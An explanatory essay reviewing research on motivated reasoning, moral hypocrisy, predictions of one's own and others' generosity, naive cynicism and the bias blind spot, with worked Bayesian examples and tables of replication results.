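Suppose that a supporter of some policy thinks it 80 per cent likely to work, and a sceptic thinks it 20 per cent likely. Neither cares which of them is right. Before learning the result of a new study, both think there is a 50 per cent chance that the study is sound. A sound study gets the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and an unsound one 50 per cent of the time. They then learn that the study found the policy fails.

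For the supporter, a sound study could produce this result in two ways. The policy might work and the study might be wrong, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Or the policy might fail and the study might be right, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Together these come to 0.26, whereas an unsound study would produce the result with a probability of 0.5. The supporter's confidence that the study is sound should therefore be

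0.26 / (0.26 + 0.5) = 34 per cent

For the sceptic, the probability that a sound study would produce this result is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74, so the sceptic's confidence should be

0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5) = 60 per cent

The supporter now thinks that the study is probably bad, and the sceptic thinks that it is probably good. They disagree only because the sceptic thought a sound study was more likely to get this result. *Reasoning about climate change* argues more generally that it can be rational to suspect the source of a report that conflicts with much of what someone knows about a subject. Tests of politically motivated reasoning therefore have to take prior beliefs into account. If a link between party and judgement disappears once a test does so, that link is not evidence of a motive.

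An experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Koehler, published in 1993, suggests that prior belief can bias how people judge evidence more or less by itself. Koehler gave science graduate students background reading on two fictitious scientific controversies, which led them to expect one answer, and then asked them to assess research reports. The students rated reports more highly when the results agreed with what they had come to expect, although they probably had little at stake in either controversy. About two thirds said the results had not influenced their assessments, but these students were influenced just as much as those who admitted they might have been.

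### Did the evidence drive people apart?

Prior belief explains the ratings in the death-penalty experiment, but it does not as easily explain why the two groups moved apart. In the example above, the unfavourable study lowers the supporter's confidence in the policy from 80 to 63 per cent and the sceptic's from 20 to 10 per cent. Both move towards the study's result, even though the supporter thinks the study is probably bad. If a second, independent study of the same kind then found that the policy works, they would return to 80 and 20. On these assumptions, people who became more extreme after seeing one study on each side would not be following Bayes' rule.

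This part of the 1979 result has held up worst. Lord and colleagues asked students how much their opinions had changed, which is not the same as measuring opinions before and after. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four further studies and again found that people favoured evidence that supported their views. On capital punishment, people again said they had become more extreme. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured opinions before and after has found the groups moving apart. A few individuals may still become more extreme. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that people do shift from a moderate position to a more extreme one after seeing mixed evidence, but infrequently.

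In 2014, Guess and Coppock repeated the original procedure online with 118 people. Supporters rated the quality of the study finding deterrence 3.2 points higher than that of the other study, and opponents rated it 2.8 points lower, close to the Stanford students' ratings. Participants also said that their views had become more extreme. Guess and Coppock accepted the original data but objected that everyone had read the same mixture of evidence, so there was no comparison group to show what effect the evidence had.

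They therefore randomly assigned other participants to read different numbers of studies for and against deterrence. These participants moved in the direction of the evidence they received. Conservatives became less confident that the death penalty reduces crime, by about half a point on a seven-point scale for each unfavourable study. In another experiment, videos against raising the minimum wage lowered the hourly amount people preferred by about $1.40 among Democrats and $1.05 among Republicans. Videos in favour raised it by about $1.50 among Democrats and $0.80 among Republicans.

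People can apparently call a study poor and still learn something from it. A low mark for an unwelcome study in the 1979 ratings may therefore not mean that the person refused to take in the evidence.

### Are better reasoners more partisan?

In 2017 Kahan and three colleagues published an experiment that seemed to show that partisans who are good at reasoning misread evidence more than other partisans do. If carelessness were the cause, they should misread it less. The experiment asked Americans to interpret a small table of numbers, which were about a skin cream for some participants and about gun control and crime for others.

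The task is harder than it looks. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* illustrates it with these fictional figures.

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75 per cent of the cities with gun control in the table and 84 per cent of those without it, so the figures favour gun control. People often conclude that gun control increases crime because they compare only the number of cities where crime rose, 223 with gun control and 107 without, and overlook that the table includes more cities with gun control. The researchers also swapped the column labels for some participants, which reversed the right answer.

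People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On gun control, they did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics, and the gap between liberals and conservatives was widest among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues called this motivated numeracy and proposed that people who can work out the percentages do so selectively. With the table above, a numerate opponent of gun control likes the answer they see at first glance and stops, while a numerate supporter dislikes it, keeps looking and finds the mistake. People who are bad at fractions may get it wrong whatever their politics.

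Later studies have mostly failed to find this extra bias among skilled reasoners. If it were real, teaching people statistics might make political disagreements worse. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, tried a version about immigration with 746 people in Western Europe. Participants' politics affected how they read the figures, but the most numerate were no more divided than the rest. Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, set their analysis plan before collecting data and did not reproduce the extra bias either.

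The strongest challenge came from *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023), which used a large random sample of Americans and five contentious issues. Numerate people read the tables more accurately whether or not the answer suited their politics.

A more basic part of the 2017 result did hold up. In Stagnaro and colleagues' sample, people of all abilities were more accurate when the table favoured their own side, even after the researchers adjusted for prior beliefs. Those beliefs could affect accuracy, even though what a table shows does not depend on whether gun control works, because people check surprising answers more carefully. The adjustment makes that explanation less likely, but it can only remove as much of the beliefs' influence as the survey questions measured.

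The effect also does not appear on every political subject. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* describes a similar test with 1,114 people and scenarios about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did equally well, whichever conclusion the numbers supported.

Besides numeracy, psychologists measure cognitive reflection, the tendency to question the first answer that comes to mind. In a typical question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. If Kahan's account also holds for reflection, people who do well on such questions should be more partisan, because they are better at finding reasons to dismiss evidence they dislike.

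*Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, a registered report (a study whose plan reviewers approve before anyone collects data), found no reliable evidence that reflective people were more partisan. The estimate leaned slightly in that direction, but the researchers put the probability at 92 per cent, short of the 95 per cent they had required in advance.

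Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind over bias*, found the opposite tendency in the United Kingdom. They asked 504 people to rate nearly 5,000 news messages between them, and found motivated reasoning on several subjects, some of them not political. On the political subjects, more reflective people were probably a little less biased. The researchers also measured inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a ready response, which might help someone resist a welcome conclusion, but those results were inconclusive. Any links between these abilities and motivated reasoning are likely to be small, so being clever or careful seems neither to protect people much from political bias nor to make it much worse.

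### Trust in uninformative news

The experiments described so far share the weakness that participants expected some results more than others before they began. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided this by giving each person a message that was, by their own estimate, exactly as likely to be true as its opposite.

About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on nine political topics, including refugees and violent crime, racial discrimination in hiring, and whether girls or boys are better at maths. For each question, they gave a guess that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A computer then randomly chose either True News, which always sent a true message, or Fake News, which always sent a false one. Participants saw only a message that the right answer was higher or lower than their guess, and judged how likely it was that the message came from True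 News.

Suppose a participant guesses 50 and receives the message "higher". The message came from True News if the answer is above 50 and from Fake News if it is below. By guessing 50, the participant has judged those two possibilities equally likely, so the message is no evidence about its source. Its likelihood ratio is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so only the person's prior belief about the source and the motive term remain in the log-odds formula for motivated reasoning. Somebody without a motive should therefore trust "higher" and "lower" equally.

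Thaler's participants thought that messages favouring their own party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages favouring the other party, with a margin of error of about one point. The difference was detectable on eight of the nine topics and was larger among stronger partisans. On three neutral topics, trust was between the two political levels, as expected if wishes raise trust in welcome messages and lower it in unwelcome ones. Thaler repeated the test a year later with a preregistered plan and new participants, and got the same result.

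To illustrate how strong the wish was, suppose that people gave a welcome message a 54.5 per cent chance of being true and an unwelcome one 45.5 per cent. In each case, the wish would have had about as much effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. That effect is small, but in this experiment the wish should have had no effect at all.

The messages also affected what participants believed about the topics themselves. When they could revise their guesses, they were more likely to move away from the average guess than towards it. They also trusted Fake News more than True News on the political topics, which follows from the design. If a person's wishes have already pushed their guess too far in their party's favour, the accurate message says the answer lies in the other direction, and the false message says what they would like to hear.

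The argument depends on people giving an honest middle guess. If a participant says 50 but privately thinks the answer is probably higher, they can reasonably trust the message "higher", and their trust would look like motivated reasoning. Thaler checked for such misreporting and found that it did not explain the result. Another limitation, which Little and Nunnari point out, is that real news hardly ever consists of a message that the truth lies above or below a guess the reader has just made. Thaler's result shows that political wishes can affect trust, but not how often they determine how people interpret an ordinary article, which usually also contains some real information.

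Another way to separate a wish from a prior belief is to create the wish in the laboratory. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026), a computer picked one of two urns and drew a coloured ball from it, and participants judged which urn it had picked. In some rounds, participants earned more if the computer had picked a particular urn. The computer used one of two arrangements of balls, and participants did not know which, so the ball's colour could point to either urn.

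The extra payment raised people's belief in the profitable urn by only 1.7 percentage points on average. Most participants weighed both possible arrangements, as Bayes' rule requires, and the money barely affected them. But about 17 per cent seemed to choose whichever arrangement fitted the ball best and ignore the other, and their belief rose by 8.4 points. Qiao suggests that wishes influence such people more because a wish can tip them from one explanation to another, which may change their conclusion completely. Participants with more extreme opinions about the economy were more likely to reason this way. Political evidence is often open to several explanations, so the finding may also apply to politics, although the experiment did not involve political judgments.

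Earlier experiments that compared people's reactions to good and bad news had produced mixed results. Thaler attributes this partly to people reacting too little to news of any kind, which can hide a modest effect of motive. The results from uninformative messages and assigned payments are harder to explain without motive. They show that wishes affect both political and non-political judgements, mostly by moderate amounts. People's tendency to rate agreeable studies and arguments more highly is a much larger and more famous effect, but prior belief explains it about as well as motive does. The Stanford students may well have wanted to be right about the death penalty, but their ratings cannot show how much that wish influenced them.

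### Imagining the opposite result

Five years after the original experiment, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, used the same death-penalty material to test two ways of correcting the bias. Asking people to be objective made no difference, but the bias disappeared among those asked to consider how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite.

A second experiment looked at how people test their impressions of someone's personality. Telling participants to consider the opposite again worked better than asking them to be fair. Giving them material that made the opposite possibility easier to notice, without telling them to consider it, also worked better than asking them to be fair. The two experiments had 150 participants in total.

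Asking people to be fair probably achieves little because most believe they already are. Asking how they would have judged the evidence if it had shown the opposite result gives them a specific task. Similarly, in the mock lawsuit, listing the weaknesses in one's own case narrowed the disagreement, but a warning about bias did not.

However, the supporter of the policy in the worked example had no motive, and would still have to admit to judging the study differently if it had come out the other way. The supporter would then have been 60 per cent confident that it was sound, instead of 34 per cent. It seems the exercise would push such a person to give up a reasonable inference.

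It need not, provided that the supporter judges the study's method separately from deciding what to think of the policy. The supporter's confidence in the policy fell from 80 to 63 per cent on the assumption, based on the method alone, that the study had an even chance of being sound. That calculation already includes the doubts raised by the surprising result. Suppose that the supporter instead lowers the study's chance of being sound to 34 per cent because of its result, and then treats that figure as a judgement of the method when deciding what to think of the policy. Their confidence in the policy ends up at 70 per cent, because they have counted the same prior belief twice. Asking how the study would have looked with the opposite result helps the supporter judge the method alone. They can then count their prior belief once, when deciding what to think of the policy.

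It is unclear whether considering the opposite reliably works. In a registered report published in 2023, researchers compared it with teaching people about bias and with telling them about social norms. The message about norms made people somewhat more willing to read opposing material, but none of the three techniques detectably changed how they rated evidence. Considering the opposite takes little effort and has a good rationale, but present evidence doesn't show that it makes people impartial.

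It may be more dependable to judge a study before its result is known. Reviewers of a registered report have to do this, because they approve or reject the study's method before there is a result to like or dislike.

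## Selfish motives in oneself and in other people

People can be biased about their own conduct as well as about evidence. Somebody who has just done something selfish has a reason to find it acceptable, but no such reason to excuse a stranger who did the same. Many people also believe they are more generous than others, which cannot be true of the average person.

People who believe they are less selfish than others may be thinking too well of themselves (self-flattery) or too badly of everybody else (cynicism). Both mistakes produce the same gap between what people say about themselves and what they say about others, so researchers need to know how people actually behave to tell them apart.

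### Tossing a coin in private

The psychologist Daniel Batson gave people a chance to be unfair to a stranger without getting caught. Participants had to assign one task to themselves and another to a second participant, who was fictitious and whom they would never meet. One task gave the person doing it a chance to win raffle tickets, and the other was dull and had no reward.

*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson, 1997) describes three of these studies, with 80 female students in all. In the first, nobody mentioned morality, and 16 of the 20 participants gave themselves the better task. Only one said afterwards that this was moral.

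In the second study, the researchers provided a coin and suggested tossing it as a fair way to decide. Ten of the 20 participants tossed it, in private. Nine of those ten got the better task, and so did nine of the ten who did not toss it. A fair coin would favour at least nine people out of ten in only about one in 93 sets of ten tosses. About five of the people who tossed the coin should have lost, so roughly four of them probably ignored the result or found a reason to toss again.

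Tossing the coin didn't help the stranger, but it seems to have made participants feel better. Across several of Batson's experiments, people who tossed the coin rated their conduct as more moral than did people who took the better task without tossing it. They also felt prouder and less guilty.

Some of the people who tossed the coin won honestly and had every right to feel good about it. If they rated themselves very highly, they could have raised the group's average even if those who cheated felt guilty. Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002), in *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives*, found no support for this explanation, or for the idea that people cheated because they weren't thinking about social standards at the time.

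*Moral Hypocrisy: Appearing Moral to Oneself Without Being So* (1999), by Batson and four colleagues, had already examined how people cheat and still feel moral. People might have misread the coin toss they used to assign tasks, for instance by deciding after the coin landed that heads favoured them. The researchers therefore labelled the coin so that nobody could mistake the result, but the people who tossed it still did not divide the tasks fairly.

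Alternatively, people may have known they had lost but avoided comparing their actions with their own standard of fairness. To make that comparison harder to avoid, the researchers sat some participants in front of a mirror. Of those who tossed the coin there, exactly half took the better task, and on average they rated the morality of their decision at 8.8 out of 9. Of those who faced the mirror but did not toss the coin, 62 per cent took the better task.

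Self-awareness did not always improve behaviour. In a further experiment, where participants did not have moral standards in mind before they chose, those who were more self-aware adjusted their standards to fit their behaviour and acted less morally.

Researchers disagree about whether the cheats deceived themselves or only wanted to look good to others. *Moral hypocrisy: Self-deception or impression management?* reports four studies with 320 people. Some of the studies used a dictator game, in which one person decides how to split money with another, who has no say. People would let a seemingly fair coin decide the payments only if they could fudge the result. Someone who sincerely meant to be fair would not need that option, and the paper concludes that hypocrites do not deceive themselves.

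An experiment by Jason Dana and colleagues also suggests that people care about how others see them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice and Empirical Moral Psychology*, people first decided how to divide $10 with someone else. They could then take $9 instead, and the other person would get nothing and never learn that there had been any money to divide. Eleven of 40 people took the $9, and nine of those had planned to share.

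The philosopher Maureen Sie (2015) reads Batson's results more charitably. In her view, people may care so much about morality that they deceive themselves about their motives, or they may misjudge what they ought to do in an unfamiliar experiment. The mirror result gives some support to self-deception, because a mirror does not make anybody else more likely to find out, so people who cared only about their reputation should have cheated just as often in front of it. But Batson's groups were small, and some people may fool themselves while others just hope that nobody notices.

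### The same choice made by a stranger

Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno, psychologists at Northeastern University, compared how people judge the same unfair choice in themselves and in somebody else, whereas Batson's participants judged only themselves. The science journalist Sharon Begley describes their experiment with 94 people in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*. Participants could divide two tasks between themselves and a stranger, or let a computer assign the tasks at random. The easy task was looking for hidden images in a photo, and the hard one was solving maths and logic problems.

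Other participants watched a stranger take the easy task and leave the hard one to somebody else. Both groups then rated how fair the choice was, and people rated it as fairer when they had made it themselves. The science writer Dan Jones (2011) explains that the difference between the two ratings is a measure of moral hypocrisy.

Some participants had to keep a string of digits in mind while they gave their rating. These participants judged themselves as strictly as they judged strangers (Northeastern University, 2008). Valdesolo and DeSteno concluded that people are at first just as sensitive to their own unfairness as to other people's, and then use reasoning to excuse it if they have the attention to spare.

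No correct fairness rating exists, so the gap alone does not show whether people were too easy on themselves or too hard on the stranger. But if mental load makes people as strict with themselves as with others, the more likely error is that they are normally too easy on themselves.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Working to Ignore Our Vice*, suspects that moral reflection sometimes makes people behave better and sometimes only entrenches their excuses. He once thought it improved people overall, but his work on how ethics professors behave made him doubt that view, and he saw the experiment as evidence against it. Kunda had a similar worry about people who try hard to be accurate.

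Part of the gap might arise without any wish to look good. People who took the easy task know why they did it, and may have been tired or in a hurry, but they don't know the stranger's reasons. The comparison may also be slightly unfair, because people who think it's wrong to take the easy task will tend not to take it, so they have no selfish choice of their own to rate but can still condemn a stranger's. This second problem would matter little if nearly everyone took the easy task.

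Later studies have given mixed results. In a 2007 experiment with 76 participants, Valdesolo and DeSteno used the same kind of choice to study groups. They found that people were more forgiving of members of their own group, even when the groups were meaningless. Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024) repeated the experiment with 610 participants in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*.

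The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy* describes a study in which researchers randomly labelled participants "overestimators" or "underestimators" after they had estimated how many dots were on a screen. After a short online chat about their groups, participants either assigned the easy and hard tasks or saw another person assign them. They generally rated members of the other group as having acted just as fairly as themselves. Only people who identified strongly with their label favoured their own group.

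A second experiment, with 606 Americans, used political parties instead of invented groups. Democrats and Republicans rated the choice as less fair when a member of the other party had made it, although spotting differences between pictures has nothing to do with politics. Strong partisans were not clearly more biased than weak ones. People seem to judge the same act differently depending on who did it, but less consistently than the first experiments suggested.

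In *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of mental load by asking 150 Chinese students to rate how acceptable various imagined wrongs were when they or somebody else committed them. Students in the control group rated their own wrongs about half a point more leniently. The gap was only 0.03 points among students who had to memorise strings such as "f594jn8", but about one point among those who had first done a tiring task that involved naming the colours of misleading words.

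The third group is a problem for the simplest version of Valdesolo and DeSteno's account, because tiredness should also make it harder to invent excuses. Sun and colleagues suggest that the tiring task weakened the self-control people needed to resist a double standard. The effects are also surprisingly large, with the tired and distracted groups about three standard deviations apart. The students only imagined having done something wrong, so they had no real guilt to explain away.

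The basic double standard is easier to find in questionnaires. In a Chinese study from 2026, *似德非德,何以育德?*, 885 people rated three wrongs as more acceptable when they committed them than when others did, regardless of how important being moral was to their identity. People may not treat everyone else as strictly as they treat strangers, though. In *Moral Hypercrisy in Close Relationships*, Weiss and Burgmer (2021) question how common moral hypocrisy is and use "hypercrisy" for the reverse pattern, in which people are harder on themselves than on somebody close to them.

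### Predicting one's own generosity

Unlike fairness ratings, predictions can be checked against behaviour, so Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked people to predict how they and their peers would act when they had a chance to be generous or public-spirited, and then checked what people did. David Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, summarises several of the results.

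In one study, students predicted whether they would buy a daffodil in a charity drive for the American Cancer Society. In another, students predicted whether they would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other. A third asked students whether they would vote in a presidential election. In that study, other students made the predictions about peers, and each received a few facts about one person, such as that person's interest in the election.

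If the people making the predictions are typical of the group, the gap between the two predictions splits into two errors:

prediction for self − prediction for peers = (prediction for self − actual rate) + (actual rate − prediction for peers)

The first bracket is how much people flatter themselves. The second is how cynical they are about others, and it is negative if they expect too much of others.

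| | Predicted for self | Predicted for peers | Actual rate | Self-flattery (points) | Cynicism (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil | 83% | 56% | 43% | 40 | −13 |
| Cooperating in the game | 84% | 64% | 61% | 23 | −3 |
| Voting | 90% | 67% | 61% | 29 | −6 |

People were not cynical in any of the three studies and, if anything, expected slightly too much of their peers and far too much of themselves.

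In one of the voting studies, people predicted their own behaviour only slightly better than peers who did not know them but had five pieces of information about them. People's own predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.51, and the peers' predictions correlated at 0.48. These correlations can be high even if everyone is too optimistic about voting, as long as those who are sure they will vote are much likelier to do so than those who are not. For some important outcomes, those who know a person well predict better than the person does. Dunning cites a study in which roommates and parents were better than students at predicting how long the students' romances would last.

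Dunning explains the errors by saying that people base predictions about themselves on what they intend to do, and predictions about others on the circumstances that get in the way. Someone who sincerely intends to buy a daffodil may not think about being late for a class or having no change, so the prediction can be wrong even without a wish to look good.

In an experiment that supports this, Emily Balcetis and Dunning asked students whether they would help if a research assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces. Students said they would be about 90 per cent likely to help, whether alone or in a group of three. They expected 72 per cent of others to help when alone, but only 50 per cent in a group. In reality, 50 per cent of people helped when alone and 23 per cent in a group. Students again expected too much of everyone, but they correctly predicted that being in a group would make other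 people less helpful, though they did not think it would affect them.

People make the same mistake about matters that have little to do with morality. In a budgeting study by the psychologist Derek Koehler and colleagues, participants thought a service offering savings tips and monitoring would barely affect their own chances of meeting their budget, but would make other people 17 percentage points more likely to meet theirs. The service actually raised the success rate by about 11 points.

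Culture may also affect how much people overestimate themselves. In *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?*, Balcetis, Dunning and Miller (2008) compared people from individualist cultures with people from collectivist ones, which put more emphasis on social roles and group harmony. In one study, children at a summer school in Mallorca predicted how many sweets they would donate to other children. A week later, children from countries such as Britain gave far fewer than they had predicted, while children from countries such as Spain gave about as many. Both groups accurately predicted how many sweets other children would donate.

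People sometimes behave better than they predict. In *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011) gave some participants a real chance to cheat on a maths task and asked others to predict whether they would cheat. Those who did the task cheated significantly less than the others predicted of themselves. Teper and colleagues attribute this to emotion, which people underestimate when they imagine a situation. The people making predictions seem to have overlooked how uncomfortable it is to do wrong, much as people in the daffodil study overlooked the obstacles to doing good.

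Chicago Booth's *Holier Than Thou?* describes research by Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley, who found that people think they are less evil than others, but not necessarily more virtuous. A person who admits to being no more generous than average may still confidently attribute selfish motives to other people rather than to themselves.

### Expecting self-interest from other people

People may be cynical about others when they think self-interest is involved. In 1998 the psychologists Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner compared what people said they would do, or what they thought about a policy, with what others expected them to say. One study was about giving blood. According to the essay *startling differences between humans*, 63 per cent of people said they would give blood for nothing and 73 per cent said they would for $15, but people guessed that only 32 per cent of their peers would do it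 for nothing.

The result has held up well. *Self-interest Is Overestimated* (Lyu, Ho and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the original studies with 800 people in the United States and 799 in the United Kingdom. Participants again overestimated how much payment affected people's willingness to give blood, by 0.59 standard deviations in the US sample and 0.57 in the UK sample. They also overestimated how much being a smoker affects a person's views on smoking policy, by 0.75 and 0.84 standard deviations.

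The blood study does not show how much of the gap comes from cynicism, however, because nobody checked whether the volunteers turned up. If 63 per cent of people would give blood for nothing, a guess of 32 per cent is far too cynical. But in the daffodil study, 83 per cent of students said they would buy a flower and only 43 per cent did. If the same proportion of blood volunteers kept their word, about 33 per cent of people would give blood, and the guess about peers would be almost exactly right, though there is no particular reason to expect the same proportion.

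People's answers about the $15 have a similar problem. The 10-point difference between the paid and unpaid offers comes from what people said about themselves, and the students in the jigsaw study said that being in a group would not affect them when it did. Perhaps money also sways people more than they expect. The $15 study does establish that people misjudge what others will say about themselves.

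The smoking study is better evidence of cynicism because it compares the opinions of smokers and non-smokers directly, without asking anybody to predict their own behaviour or say whether smoking had influenced their opinion. The two groups differed less than people expected. Somebody who dismisses a smoker's argument as self-interested may therefore be overestimating the effect of self-interest, although a comparison of groups can't show how much it affected any one smoker's opinion.

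People may have learned to be cynical about others' motives partly from how others describe them. Miller (2001), in *The norm of self-interest*, argues that Western cultures hold that self-interest does and should drive behaviour. This norm leads people to talk and act as though they care more about their material interests than they do. For example, someone might give to charity out of sympathy but mention only the tax relief. Others who believed such explanations could then overestimate how selfish people are without having a self-serving motive to do so.

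It is also hard to say how selfish people are in general, because their behaviour changes with the options they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites two large reviews of dictator games, in which people gave away an average of 28 and 30 per cent of their money, although they could have kept it all. But in a 2007 experiment by the economist John List, the share of people who gave anything fell from 71 per cent to 10 per cent when they could also take up to $5 from the other person, and on average they took $2.48.

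Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich studied a narrower kind of cynicism, about how people divide credit and blame. In *"Naive cynicism" in everyday theories of responsibility assessment* (1999), married couples, video game enthusiasts, debaters and darts players divided responsibility for good and bad outcomes they had produced together, and estimated how others would divide it. In the first study, spouses said how responsible they were for various desirable and undesirable events in the marriage, and guessed what their partner would claim.

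People expected others to claim too much credit and accept too little blame. *Naive Cynicism In Psychology* explains that the spouses' actual claims were fairly even-handed, since they took responsibility for some of the good events and admitted causing some of the bad ones. A later study of 38 Japanese students and their dating partners found the same expectation and traced it at least partly to a belief that the partner would be biased by self-interest.

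These studies can identify cynicism because people predicted what others would claim, and the researchers could compare those predictions with the actual claims. They did not need to know who had really caused an argument or remembered a birthday. Even if all the spouses were wrong about that, their predictions of each other's claims would still have been mistaken.

Research on how people explain success and failure shows that they do make self-serving claims, and people are sometimes good at predicting how large a bias will be. The adjudicators at the debating tournaments, for example, came close when they predicted the debaters' bias. They had watched many debates and had no stake in these. A spouse also has plenty of experience, but has an interest in who gets the credit.

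Dunning suggests that people correct predictions about themselves by asking what others would do in the same situation and expecting to do about the same. This would have made the students' predictions about daffodils and voting much more accurate. But the method is only as accurate as a person's view of others, and in the smoking study that view was too cynical. A smoker who used it to judge how much smoking had influenced their opinion of a new restriction would probably overestimate the influence.

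## Rating one's own bias against other people's

Researchers could check students' predictions that they would buy a daffodil by counting the daffodils they bought. Bias is harder to check, because nobody counts how often a person excuses their own failures or dismisses inconvenient evidence. Researchers have instead mostly compared how biased people think they are with how biased they think everyone else is. People usually give themselves the lower rating. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) named this tendency in *The Bias Blind Spot*.

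### Classmates and fellow passengers

Pronin and colleagues wrote short descriptions of eight biases that psychologists had documented. Three are motivated reasoning or close to it: taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances, reading new evidence as support for what one already believes, and letting self-interest affect one's view of the common good. The other five are liking an option more after choosing it, judging attractive people too favourably, disliking a proposal because the other side in a negotiation made it, seeing the media as hostile to one's own side, and blaming victims for misfortunes that their circumstances caused. The descriptions called each one an "effect" or a "tendency" and avoided the word "bias".

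In the first survey, 24 Stanford students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each of the eight biases, on a scale from 1 to 9. The ratings averaged 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American, and the students rated themselves lower on all eight. They may have been right, since students at a selective university could be less biased than the country as a whole. The following year, the researchers therefore asked 30 students on the same course to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank from 1.4 points to 0.8 and was clear for only four of the biases. In the third survey, 76 travellers at San Francisco airport compared themselves with the average traveller there that day, and also rated themselves as less biased.

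The later surveys also asked about procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a job will take. People did not rate themselves as less prone to these than others. Pronin and colleagues argued that vanity alone could not explain the bias ratings, because vain people would also deny procrastinating. They thought part of the reason was that people notice their own procrastination, at the latest when the deadline passes, but do not notice most of their biases.

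To test this, they had six psychology students rate 16 biases, including some new ones, for how aware people eventually become of them and how badly they reflect on a person. The travellers rated themselves about half a point less prone than others to the biases that people seldom notice, and no less prone to the noticeable ones. But the biases that people seldom notice were mostly the embarrassing ones. The travellers' claims to be less biased than others correlated at 0.70 with how embarrassing a bias was, and at only 0.42 with how hard it was to notice. If anything, this suggests that vanity matters more. The researchers concluded that the two causes reinforce each other, because people try to get rid of a serious fault once they notice it, and forgive themselves if they can't.

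### Larger samples

These surveys were small. In *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (2021), Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues repeated the comparison with 969 people in three samples, after registering their plans in advance. The table compares their average ratings with those from the original surveys, on the same nine-point scale.

| | Own bias | Others' bias | Own shortcomings | Others' shortcomings |
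|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Stanford students, compared with the average American (2002) | 5.31 | 6.75 | – | – |
| 30 Stanford students, compared with classmates (2002) | 5.05 | 5.85 | 5.68 | 5.05 |
| 45 Hong Kong students (2021) | 5.60 | 6.35 | 6.20 | 6.49 |
| 303 Americans online (2021) | 4.64 | 5.78 | 5.35 | 5.87 |
| 621 Americans online (2021) | 4.69 | 6.48 | 5.52 | 6.25 |

The bias blind spot appeared in every sample. The pooled effect was 1.00 standard deviations, compared with 0.86 in the original survey of classmates. The margin of error on the pooled figure was about a third of a standard deviation. The Hong Kong students showed the bias even though they were taking a social psychology class and already knew something about biases in judgement.

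One of the original results did not hold up. With a larger sample, Chandrashekar and colleagues found that participants also claimed to procrastinate less than others, fear public speaking less and plan better, by 0.34 standard deviations. The original survey was probably too small to detect this. People do seem to flatter themselves about faults they can see, which weakens the argument against vanity as an explanation. But the gap was clearly larger for biases than for these shortcomings, and the difference in visibility may explain the rest.

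### When the gap is an error

Most people can be less biased than average, if the average is the mean. Suppose that nine people have a bias of 1 and a tenth has a bias of 11. The mean is 2, so nine of the ten are less biased than average and would be right to say so. Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), explaining the name in *Bias Blind Spot*, nearly say that this is impossible and that most people who claim to be less biased than average must therefore be wrong.

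The average of everyone's answers is more informative than the number of people who claim to be better. In this group, nine people are 1 point below the mean and one person is 9 points above it, so the differences cancel out. They do so in any group:

average of (own bias − group mean) = group mean − group mean = 0

The members of a group cannot, on average, be less biased than the group's average. The Stanford students' ratings of their own bias averaged 5.05, but they rated the class's average bias at 5.85. If they used the scale the same way for themselves and for others, at least one of those figures is wrong.

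This argument works only when people rate the group they belong to. It doesn't apply to Stanford students comparing themselves with the average American, and it applies only loosely to Americans who take surveys online, because they may not be typical of the country.

People may also take "the average person" to mean the median person, the one in the middle when everyone is ranked by bias. If nine people had a bias of 11 and one had a bias of 1, the median would be 11 but the mean would be 10, so truthful self-ratings would average 1 point below the median person. But a group's median is never more than one standard deviation from its mean. In the largest 2021 sample, the standard deviation of self-ratings was 1.3 points, and the gap between self-ratings and ratings of the average person was 1.8. If those people were representative, this reading of "average" could not explain the whole gap.

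Even where there must be an error, it could be in either rating. People might underestimate their own bias or overestimate other people's, as the spouses did when they guessed how much credit their partners would claim. The gap also doesn't show who is wrong. In the group of ten, the person with a bias of 11 might claim a bias of 1, just as the other nine do. So a low self-rating is no evidence that a particular person is deluded, and little evidence that they are fair-minded.

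### Defending a flattering rating

Pronin and colleagues also asked 91 Stanford students to compare themselves with the average student there on three good qualities (dependability, objectivity and consideration for others) and three bad ones (snobbery, deceptiveness and selfishness). Overall, 79 of them rated themselves better than average. On the next page they read that 70 to 80 per cent of people do this, and had to say how the most accurate and objective measures available would rate them.

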